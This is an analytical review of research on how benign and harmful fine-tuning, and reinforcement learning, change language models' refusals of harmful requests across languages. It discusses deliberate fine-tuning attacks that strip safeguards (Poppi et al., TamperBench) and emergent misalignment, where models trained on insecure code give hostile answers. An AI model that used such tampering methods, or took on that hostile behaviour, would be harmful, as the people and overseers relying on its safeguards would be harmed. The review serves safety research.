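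The team trained adapters on six chat models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, two each from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families. The 162 main runs covered each model in nine languages with three random seeds, using a scaling ratio of 8 and one pass over the data. Further checks with longer training, weaker adapters and larger models brought the total to 357 runs.

Hawkins and colleagues built a multilingual version of SORRY-Bench for the tests, with 440 requests per language. That number matches the March 2025 version of SORRY-Bench (2025), which excludes impersonation because the topic's definition was ambiguous and most models complied with such requests. They translated the requests with Google Translate because language models had often refused to do so in early pilots. They published both the multilingual test and the training data.

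Each fine-tuned model answered the requests in English and in its fine-tuning language, which covers 17 of the 81 possible pairings of fine-tuning and evaluation language. The main experiment therefore did not measure how English fine-tuning affects refusals in Portuguese or Hindi, although most people probably fine-tune in English.

### Results by model

The table gives compliance rates for the smallest model in each family. The team also trained weaker adapters on these three models, with a scaling ratio of 2. "Local" means the requests were in the fine-tuning language.

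| Model | Fine-tuning language | English, before | English, ratio 2 | English, ratio 8 | Local, before | Local, ratio 2 | Local, ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% | – | – | – |
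| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

Gemma-3-1B lost the most refusals. At a ratio of 8, its English compliance rate more than doubled in all three cases in the table.

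English fine-tuning barely changed Gemma-3-4B's compliance rate in English, but after Portuguese fine-tuning the model complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. A developer who trained and tested it only in English would have had no warning that Portuguese fine-tuning could have this effect. The multiple alone doesn't show how many percentage points compliance rose, since a rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 5% to 20% are both fourfold.

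Llama-3.2-3B complied more often in English after fine-tuning in any of the nine languages. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rate in English rose by 3.9 points after fine-tuning in English, but by 15.0 points after Portuguese and 16.0 after Hindi.

These English results are the most reliable part of the study because neither the requests nor the answers needed translation. The one complication is that Hawkins and colleagues found a few cases where models answered English requests in the language of their fine-tuning, and this happened less often in the larger models.

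It is less clear why Portuguese and Hindi data did more damage to English refusals than English data with the same content. The language itself may be the reason, but so may machine translation, which was used for every set except the English one. Translated text may be further from a model's usual style, and style seems to matter, since Llama-3.2-1B kept more of its refusals when Fraser and colleagues trained it on its own answers. The Hindi translations also used a more detailed instruction than the other languages. After a reviewer noticed that the first Hindi translations kept many English words, the team told the translation model to use everyday Hindi and no Latin letters except in numbers.

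### Why Qwen3-0.6B complied less

Qwen3-0.6B complied with 83.2% of the English requests before fine-tuning, which left little room for that rate to rise. All its compliance rates in the table fell, and training on Hindi data lowered even the English rate to 36.5%.

Hawkins and colleagues suspected a breakdown because compliance also fell on harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Greater caution could also have caused that drop.

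They also measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). One pass of fine-tuning lowered perplexity on English Wikipedia text, with no drastic differences between models. In tests on Wikipedia text in each fine-tuning language, only Irish stood out consistently, though its perplexity fell for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Llama. These results don't suggest a general collapse, but a model that predicts Wikipedia well can still write nonsense in response to a harmful request.

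*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* recommends measuring the perplexity of the model's own answers to the safety requests instead, which can expose garbled answers that a judge model has misclassified. The study fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen3 models on English tasks with checkable answers. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. The judge model, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe, and Qwen3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

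Other results from that experiment show that a Qwen3 model can become safer after harmless fine-tuning while it gets better at its new task. Training on school mathematics problems reduced Qwen3-4B's harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5% and raised its accuracy in mathematics from 57.7% to 72.8%. Training on science questions with written-out reasoning reduced harmful answers to 14.2% and raised accuracy on that task from 29.5% to 75.3%. Qwen3-0.6B is much smaller and may have degraded, but the drop in its compliance is not enough to show that it did.

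### Compliance and general ability

For most of the six models, Hawkins and colleagues found no clear link between changes in compliance with harmful requests and changes in general ability. After fine-tuning, Gemma-3-1B complied with about as many harmless requests as before, but far more harmful ones. Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones. Qwen3-4B behaved somewhat like the smaller Qwen3 model, but only after training in Irish, Portuguese or Spanish.

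A developer therefore can't rely on ordinary tests of ability to detect a drop in refusals. A model adapted to Portuguese may write good Portuguese and do well on general tasks, yet be much less likely to refuse than before.

A model can also comply more often without giving more dangerous answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, compliance rates were generally higher than rates of harmful answers, because models often gave a safe answer without refusing. As Llama-3.2-1B was trained longer on Alpaca, it complied more often but gave fewer harmful answers. The study used the judge released with SORRY-Bench to measure compliance and Llama Guard to measure harm. Hawkins and colleagues measured only compliance, so some of the increases they found may include harmless answers.

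### Resource level and translation quality

Released models often comply more in low-resource languages, so Hawkins and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning in those languages also does the most harm. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare two rankings of the nine languages, one by resource level and the other by the ratio of compliance after fine-tuning to compliance before. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly, and −1 that they are reversed.

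| Model | Local evaluation | English evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.70 (p = 0.035) | 0.57 (p = 0.106) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 (p = 0.005) | 0.16 (p = 0.689) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.45 (p = 0.224) | 0.40 (p = 0.288) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.23 (p = 0.560) | −0.11 (p = 0.772) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 (p = 0.078) | 0.24 (p = 0.533) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 (p = 0.426) | 0.56 (p = 0.114) |

All six local correlations are positive, so compliance tended to rise by a larger factor in high-resource languages. This is consistent with the tests of released models, which measured compliance before any further fine-tuning. Compliance in a low-resource language can start high and then change little.

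Each correlation is based on only nine languages, so it has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and only two of the 12 do. Adjusting for 12 tests lowers the significance threshold to p = 0.004, which even the correlation for Llama-3.2-1B narrowly misses. Hawkins and colleagues observed that the link weakens as models get larger, but the drop from 0.84 to 0.62 between the two Llama models could easily be due to chance.

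Resource level also leaves large differences unexplained. Portuguese and Hindi are both at level 4, yet Llama-3.2-1B's compliance nearly doubled in Portuguese and fell by 40% in Hindi.

Irish complicates the correlation with resource level because it is the only language at level 2 and has the worst data. Native speakers reviewed a tenth of each training set and judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate and another 26% only partly accurate. In every other language, they judged at most 2% inaccurate. Hawkins and colleagues suggested that this could explain the low compliance of models trained on Irish. If so, part of the correlation is due to poor translation. In Tagalog, which is at level 3, 2% of the examples were seriously wrong and 39% had smaller errors.

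Local results in Irish and Tagalog are also less certain because of the errors in translating answers back into English. These errors could create a false change only if fine-tuning made the answers easier or harder to translate. That seems possible where a model had begun to write badly, as Qwen3-0.6B may have done in Hindi.

### Weaker adapters

A scaling ratio of 8 makes the adapter strong, so the results might be due to harsh training. Hawkins and colleagues therefore repeated some runs at a ratio of 2. They chose Portuguese and Hindi because fine-tuning on these languages had produced Gemma-3-1B's highest local and English compliance rates, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for an average language.

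All ten Gemma and Llama compliance rates in the table were still higher at a ratio of 2 than before fine-tuning, eight of them by at least 6.6 points. But Llama-3.2-1B's English rate rose by just 0.5 points after English fine-tuning, well within sampling error, so Hawkins and colleagues overstated the result when they wrote that every fine-tuned model changed significantly at this setting.

The weaker adapters also change the answer to a question at the centre of the study, whether fine-tuning does more damage in its own language or in English. The next table gives ΔG, the rise in the fine-tuning language minus the rise in English, in percentage points:

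| Model | Fine-tuning language | ΔG at ratio 2 | ΔG at ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | +18.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | +12.1 | −21.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | +5.1 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | −6.2 | −25.3 |

Hindi fine-tuning weakened Gemma-3-1B's refusals more in Hindi than in English with the weaker adapter (a ratio of 2), but more in English than in Hindi with the stronger one (a ratio of 8). The odds of compliance followed the same pattern. They multiplied by 3.8 in Hindi and 1.9 in English at a ratio of 2, and by 3.6 in Hindi and 7.7 in English at a ratio of 8. Each ΔG has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

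The reversal happened because English compliance kept rising as the adapter got stronger, while Hindi compliance had already levelled off at 43%. A weak adapter may mostly affect the language it was trained on, while a strong one may also affect English. The stronger adapter may also have damaged the models' Hindi, so that fewer answers counted as compliance. Llama's Hindi rate fell below its starting value at a ratio of 8, which fits this second explanation. In either case, a claim that fine-tuning is worse in one language than in another needs to include the adapter's strength.

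Training for three passes over the data instead of one rarely changed English compliance much, but it often lowered local compliance. After five passes, compliance frequently dropped to zero, which Hawkins and colleagues attributed to a collapse in ability.

### Learning rates and the choice of data

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage to safety that people blame on harmless data. They fine-tuned several models in English, including Llama-3.2-1B, on general instruction datasets such as Dolly. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings reduced the compliance rate from 16.0% to 4.6% while the model stayed about as useful. Using a running average of the weights, which keeps the model closer to its original state, reduced the rate to about 3%.

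If this holds in other languages, careful training could prevent a large part of the damage that Hawkins and colleagues measured. But the rates are not directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues used different requests and a different scoring method. They counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals, so an answer that apologises and then helps would count as safe.

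Kim and colleagues also found that compliance depended on which harmless dataset they used for training. The compliance rate was 16.0% after training on Dolly and 18.5% after training on Alpaca, but 0.0% and 0.2% after training on samples of ORCA. They measured how closely each dataset resembled a safety dataset, but the similarities were all so low that they doubted this could fully explain the difference. Hawkins and colleagues used a single set of 1,000 examples, so another harmless set might have produced much smaller changes in all nine languages.

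Two 2026 studies suggest that mild training settings do not always preserve a model's safety. In *DataRx*, a Mistral model with weak initial safeguards became substantially less safe even at a learning rate the study described as conservative (0.00002). Higher learning rates also usually improved results on the new task, which gives developers a reason to use them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* trained two Llama-3-8B adapters on 7,473 school mathematics problems at a scaling ratio of 2, and both models then refused less often. Their refusals were probably easier to lose than usual because the mathematics training changed the same adapters that had earlier learned to refuse.

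Because reasonable settings depend on the purpose of the training, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues that researchers should choose them by how well the model learns a specific task. In its experiments, safety generally got worse during the first two passes over the data and then improved. By the last pass, when accuracy was usually highest, the two 8-billion-weight models gave about as many harmful answers as they had at the start. Hawkins and colleagues had no such task to help them decide when to stop training. Their main results come from a single pass over a much smaller dataset, so they may have tested some models while safety was temporarily worse.

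### Larger models

Small models seem to be more fragile, and all six in the main experiment were small. Hawkins and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the 8B and 14B Qwen models on the English and Hindi data, at a scaling ratio of 2. The two families still followed different patterns. The Qwen models started with higher compliance rates and became less compliant after fine-tuning, though the size of the drop varied by language. Llama-3.1-8B complied more often in English after fine-tuning.

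English data raised this Llama model's English compliance more than Hindi data did. Llama-3.2-1B showed the reverse at the same ratio, with a rise of 0.5 points after English fine-tuning and 8.5 points after Hindi. A model's family may therefore help predict whether compliance will rise or fall, but the most damaging fine-tuning language can differ between two models in the same family.

### Models that communities have adapted

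Nobody appears to have repeated the nine-language experiment. The related 2026 experiments above used English data, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* lists effects in other languages as future work. Some evidence comes from models that people have already adapted to a language for everyday use.

Fine-tuning a model in a new language does not always leave it with weak refusals. Defne-llama3.1-8B is a version of Llama-3.1 that members of the open-source community fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) tested it on MultiJail in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*. They found compliance rates of 2.9% in Turkish and 0.9% in English, or about nine and three harmful answers to 315 requests. Its highest rate among the six languages tested was 7.4%, in Bengali.

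The Turkish result is weaker evidence against Hawkins and colleagues than it may seem. Poppi and colleagues give no Turkish rate for the original Llama-3.1, so the size of any change is unknown. They used machine-translated Turkish requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed, which keeps the rates low. SORRY-Bench seems to contain many requests that models are more willing to answer, since even the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B complied with 34.5% of the benchmark's requests in English. The Turkish model could have become more willing to answer these milder requests without doing much worse on MultiJail.

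*IndoSafety* (2025), a test of safety in Indonesian languages, found that another regional model, Sailor2, was the least safe of the models it compared. In one part of the test, 36.7% of Sailor2's answers were unsafe, and in the other, 32% to 40% were. This too is a single measurement of a finished model. Sailor2's developers may have given it little safety training to begin with, in which case adapting it to the region would not have removed many refusals.

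## Fine-tuning on harmful data in one language

Some researchers have fine-tuned models on examples of complying with harmful requests, all in one language, and then tested them in several. The models see no harmful examples in the other languages during fine-tuning, so a rise in compliance there shows that the effect of the training has spread. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals as a side effect, so researchers need to compare the two before attributing the rise to the harmful content.

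Screening English training data for harmful content would protect refusals in English if harmful data affected only the language it was written in. If the effect spreads, harmful data in any language could weaken refusals in all of them. Poppi and colleagues therefore recommend filtering training data in every language. Filtering could help companies that offer fine-tuning as a service and people who fine-tune in good faith, but nobody can enforce it on a model whose weights are public.

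### Damage that spreads from English

Poppi and colleagues reported the first result of this kind in 2024 and published it in 2025. They used Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both of which newer models have since replaced. The table gives Qwen's compliance rates before and after fine-tuning on harmful English data, with the compliance gaps calculated from them:

| Evaluation language | Before | After | Rise in points | Gap before | Gap after |
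|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 50.8 | – | – |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 48.6 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 44.1 | +6.1 | −0.6 |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 39.1 | +3.4 | −8.3 |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 31.0 | +9.0 | −10.8 |

Compliance rose steeply in all five languages, although the harmful data was only in English. Bengali had the highest compliance rate before fine-tuning and the lowest afterwards. MultiJail has 315 requests per language, so the gaps with English after fine-tuning have a margin of error of about 8 points. The Bengali gap is clearly larger than that and the Arabic gap is only just larger, while the Chinese and Italian gaps could easily be due to chance.

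After fine-tuning, Qwen complied with four in ten harmful Bengali requests, more than four times as many as before. Someone who looked only at the negative gap might miss this and conclude that the model's safeguards had held up in Bengali.

Llama-3.1-8B lost even more of its refusals. Its compliance rate rose from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic and from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali. Bengali started 8.5 points above Italian and ended 1 point below it.

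Harmful data in languages other than English had the same broad effect. After training on Chinese data, Qwen complied more often in English than in Chinese. Poppi and colleagues suggest that Chinese training may leave more of the original safeguards in place, that English may be easier to damage, or that the judge models may be more sensitive in some languages than in others. Gemma-3-1B also complied more often in English than in Hindi after strong fine-tuning on harmless Hindi data.

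Newer models do not seem to be much more resistant. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including several from the Qwen3 family, and found that deliberate tampering could make every one much more harmful with little loss of general ability.

### Why compliance rose least in Bengali

One possible reason is that fine-tuning damaged Qwen's Bengali. On Poppi and colleagues' translated multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen's Bengali score fell from 50.5% to 42.0%. Guessing on the four-option test would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. The drop was almost the same after training on Italian or Chinese data. Poppi and colleagues concluded from the test that the models had kept their multilingual ability, which is fair for most of the languages.

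The other scores fit this explanation fairly well. Compliance rose most in English and Chinese, where Qwen's test scores rose slightly. It rose less in Italian and Arabic, where scores fell by 3 to 4 points, and least in Bengali, where scores fell most. Five languages are too few to confirm it, but a model that has become worse at Bengali will probably give fewer answers that a judge recognises as harmful.

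The two judge models may also have missed more harmful answers in Bengali, and requiring both to agree would magnify any such difference. If each judge caught 90% of harmful answers in English and 80% in Bengali, with independent errors and no false alarms, together they would catch 81% and 64%. A true compliance rate of 62.7% in both languages would then appear as 50.8% in English and 40.1% in Bengali, almost exactly the rates in the table. These error rates are invented, but they illustrate how a modest difference in the judges' accuracy between languages could create the whole negative gap.

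Missed answers and poor Bengali would both make the measured 31-point rise an underestimate, so neither explanation casts doubt on the main result.

### Mixed-language requests to Tiny Aya

Many multilingual people switch languages within a sentence. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a May 2026 blog post from Cohere Labs, describes how a volunteer team fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmful data and tested it with harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. The team based the requests on recent news so that the model's training data was less likely to contain similar ones. Native or near-native speakers checked the requests.

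So many answers were unclear that the team gave its judge model a third label for them, "confused".

Before any fine-tuning, Tiny Aya Global refused 66% of the mixed-language requests and gave confused answers to about 30%. A judge that could choose only between safe and unsafe would have rated 96% of its answers safe. After fine-tuning on English data, 44% to 45% of answers were confused. The volunteers argue that the confusion comes from the model itself and not from harmful training. The model did give confused answers before fine-tuning, but their share grew by about half afterward, so fine-tuning may well have made the confusion worse.

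If 45% of answers are confused and the judge counts them all as safe, a model that never refuses will still be scored as 45% safe, so a two-way label can't distinguish confusion from refusal. Confusion may no longer prevent harmful answers once a model understands such requests better, and Cohere Labs cannot predict whether the model would then refuse or comply.

Tiny Aya's results also depended strongly on the adapter settings. After training on the same number of examples, the rate of harmful answers rose sharply with one setting but stayed much lower with another. A team that tried only one setting could have reported that the model was fragile or that it was fairly robust, depending on which setting it chose.

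This preliminary work covers one model family and two language pairs, with two more in progress, and the volunteers had little computing power. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), an overview of community projects, states that safety results differed markedly between mixed and single-language requests. But the blog post gives no rates for the same requests in a single language, so the size of that difference is unknown. It is also unclear how much of the confusion comes from mixing languages and how much from requests that would be difficult for the model even in one language.

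### Emergent misalignment across languages

Harmful training can also change how a model answers harmless questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training.

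The study measured broad misbehaviour with eight open-ended questions. One judge model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. These harm scores can change without a change in the compliance rate. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour.

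*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, examined whether this misbehaviour crosses languages. Joana da Matta and five others fine-tuned Tiny Aya models on harmful English text and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The misbehaviour spread to all seven other languages and was strongest in those that overlapped most with a shared direction in the model's activations.

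Some of the unevenness between languages may come from how closely a question resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers were more common when a question's format was closer to that of the training examples. A Yoruba question resembles English training text less than an English question does, so effects might be weaker in some languages even if the model had changed in the same way across all of them. Removing incoherent answers could also distort a comparison between languages, because it would leave fewer answers to judge in a language the model writes badly.

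It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond Tiny Aya, which has only 3.35 billion weights. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models and the most in GPT-4.1, at about 50%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal among 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. If narrow harmful training does not make a model misbehave broadly in English, there may be no broad misbehaviour to spread to other languages.

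### Harmful and harmless data compared

In these experiments, fine-tuning on harmful data increased compliance or misbehaviour in every tested language. Harmless data had mixed effects in the nine-language experiment, sometimes within a single model. When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B in languages other than English, it generally complied less often in English but much more often in the fine-tuning language. Llama-3.2-3B complied more often in English after every run, but of the non-English runs, only those in Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish made it comply more often in the fine-tuning language.

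This is probably because harmful examples directly teach a model to comply with harmful requests, and this behavior carries over to other languages. Harmless examples don't teach this directly, so their effect depends more on the model, the language and the training settings.

The difference in starting rates also exaggerates the contrast. Before fine-tuning, the models Poppi and colleagues used complied with fewer than 10% of requests in each of the five languages, so their rates had little room to fall. Qwen3-0.6B, whose compliance fell after harmless training, had started far higher. Low starting rates cannot explain rises of 31 points or more, but they make it less surprising that compliance rose in every language.

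The two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Poppi and colleagues | Hawkins and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two, with 7 and 8 billion weights | Six, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights |
| Training examples | 100, harmful | 1,000, harmless |
| Requests | MultiJail and the Aya red-teaming prompts | SORRY-Bench |
| What counts as compliance | Two judges both find the answer harmful | One judge finds that the answer complies |
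| Evaluation languages | Several, including some absent from the training data | English and the fine-tuning language |

Hawkins and colleagues used ten times as many examples, so a smaller training set does not explain the milder average effect of harmless data. But the training settings, which determine how far each example moves the weights, also differed. The tests count compliance differently too, so a 20-point rise on one is not equivalent to a 20-point rise on the other.

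Llama-3.1-8B, the only model both teams used, complied more often in English after either kind of training. The sizes of the two increases are not comparable because the tests differed.

The choice of evaluation languages matters most for measuring whether the effects of fine-tuning spread to other languages. Hawkins and colleagues did not test models fine-tuned on English data in other languages, so they have no result comparable to the main result from Poppi and colleagues.

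*TamperBench* compares the two kinds of data more fairly, because Hossain and colleagues applied both to the same models and used the same test. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after deliberate attacks and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. These scores are not compliance rates, because they also reflect how specific and convincing the answers are. Both averages come from the most damaging settings found in a search that limited the loss of general ability, so ordinary harmless fine-tuning would probably score lower. The scores are published by model and type of tampering but not by evaluation language, so they cannot show whether damage from harmless data spreads across languages as widely as damage from harmful data.

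## What reinforcement learning updates do to refusals

In the fine-tuning experiments described so far, models learned to copy example answers. Reinforcement learning instead makes a model's own highly rewarded answers more likely. People use it to teach skills such as mathematics, where a program can check each answer, and to make models safer by rewarding safe answers. Safety training changes refusals on purpose, but mathematics training can also change them as a side effect. Almost all the evidence on both uses comes from tests in English.

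### Rewards for correct mathematics and code

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained using automatically checked rewards to the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Five were trained on mathematics and one on coding. It also included two models that other teams had fine-tuned on reasoning examples. All the models answered 1,418 English prompts from five test sets, mostly harmful requests, and a classifier marked each answer as harmful or not.

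On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can raise ability while keeping safety intact. The table gives the rates for each model, calculated by weighting the five sets by their number of prompts:

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change in points |
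|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2 |
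| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34 |

The average fall in harmful answers comes entirely from the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to most prompts and so had few refusals to lose. The other four rates rose slightly. Only the rise for the 32-billion-parameter model exceeds its margin of error of about 2.4 points, and it came mainly from the largest test set, where harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. In this study, models that had already learned to refuse therefore lost a few refusals, but far fewer than after supervised fine-tuning.

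These models also improved little at mathematics. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model went from 77.2% to 76.2% after mathematics training, and the larger one went from 81.6% to 82.2%. The two supervised models reached 93.2% and 91.6%. Reinforcement learning may have preserved refusals partly because it changed these models so little. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 63.6% to 80.2% with GRPO, but none of the mathematics runs produced a large gain in a model that refused reliably before training.

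Other results are mixed. Olmo 3's safety score rose by 3.0 points during a reinforcement learning stage that had no safety domain, but *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that reason their way out of their safety training after benign reasoning training.

### Why refusals might stay the same

Cho and colleagues explain the stability with the goal of the training, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. For a given request, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The model that best meets this goal gives y the probability:

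p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. Let w(y) = p*(y)/p₀(y) be the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, and let s(y) be 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 if it is not. Since w averages 1 under the starting model:

change in refusal rate = average of (w × s) − average of s = covariance of w and s

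All averages here are over the starting model's answers. If the reweighting does not depend on whether an answer is a refusal, the covariance is zero and the refusal rate stays the same. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time, and training multiplies the probability of every refusal by 0.9 and of every other answer by 1.15, the refusal rate falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives a limit:

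|change in refusal rate| ≤ √(χ² × p(1 − p))

Here p is the starting refusal rate, p(1 − p) is the variance of refusal, and χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the variance of w. In the example, χ² is 0.015 and the limit is 6 points, exactly how far refusals fell. Cho and colleagues published a looser limit, √χ², which leaves out the refusal variance.

With a divergence of 0.04, the looser limit is 20 points for any model. The tighter limit is 4.4 points where the model refuses 95% of the time and 9.8 points where it refuses 60% of the time. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that the same amount of reweighting could move refusals more than twice as far in a language where the model refuses less reliably.

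### Harmful requests outside the training data

The limit holds for any request in any language, but only if χ² is the divergence on that request. Training penalises the average divergence over the training prompts. If those are English mathematics problems, the objective does not limit how far the model drifts on a harmful request in Swahili.

In their proof, Cho and colleagues find the best answer probabilities for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on a mathematics problem can also change its answers to unrelated requests. The theory predicts no change in refusals if the reward is zero for everything outside mathematics, but it does not account for this spillover.

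The penalty was also very weak in Cho and colleagues' own training runs, with β at 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the theoretical optimum at these settings almost never gives a wrong answer. On a problem that the starting model solved half of the time, every correct answer would become twice as likely, and χ² would be about 1. The limit would then allow refusals to change by as much as 50 points. The stability they measured probably comes more from early stopping and small updates than from the penalty.

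In a test of accuracy rather than refusals, Chaudhry trained one model with rewards assigned by coin toss, regardless of whether its answers were correct. By the covariance argument, its accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. This was a single run with no penalty, so it does not contradict the theorem, but it does show that a reward unrelated to a behaviour can damage that behaviour in practice.

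To apply the limit to Swahili, a researcher would have to estimate χ² from the model's answers to harmful Swahili requests before and after training. The researcher could already measure the change in refusal rate directly from those answers.

### When every answer earns the same reward

Rewarding safe answers directly raises a different problem, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. This does little harm when all the answers are safe, but it matters when they are all unsafe, since that is when the model most needs to change. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on harmful prompts and found that half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe.

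The problem could be worst in the languages where a model refuses least. If the model gives a safe answer 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight answers contain both safe and unsafe ones. Sampling 64 answers per prompt raises this to 47%, but requires generating eight times as much text. These figures are also calculated rather than measured, since Chen and colleagues did not compare languages.

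When the rewards are equal, other parts of the objective determine the update. GRPO recipes often include a bonus for varied answers, and if all the answers the model is likely to produce are unsafe, this bonus spreads probability across more kinds of unsafe answer. Chen and colleagues observed this in training, where unsafe answers to difficult prompts stayed common and became more varied in meaning.

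Graded rewards make exact ties rarer, but the least bad of eight unsafe answers may then count as a success. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving every compliant answer a reward of 0 and every refusal at least 0.55, with a bonus for quality. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 800 harmful requests that it already refused and about 800 disguised ones selected because it had answered them. The answers within most groups still agreed, yet after GRPO the model refused 48% of the disguised requests, compared with none before. Part of that rise could be chance, because the model might have refused some of these requests on another attempt even without training.

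Both teams ended up adding supervised fine-tuning. Markasserithodi and colleagues collected the GRPO-trained model's best refusals and trained the model to give them consistently. Chen and colleagues gave the model a safe example answer to copy for each harmful prompt. In one version of their method, this raised the share of safe answers during training from 24.3% to 49.7%. To do the same in a low-resource language, a developer would need good refusals in that language.

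### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained reasoning models to be safer with both methods, using the same prompts from a dataset called STAR-1. For reinforcement learning they used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, and a separate reward model that scored the answers. The table gives refusal rates on AIR-Bench, a test of harmful requests, along with the results of supervised fine-tuning on two other safety datasets:

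| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 40% |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 25% | 29% |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 41% | 43% |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 59% | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 66% | 58% |

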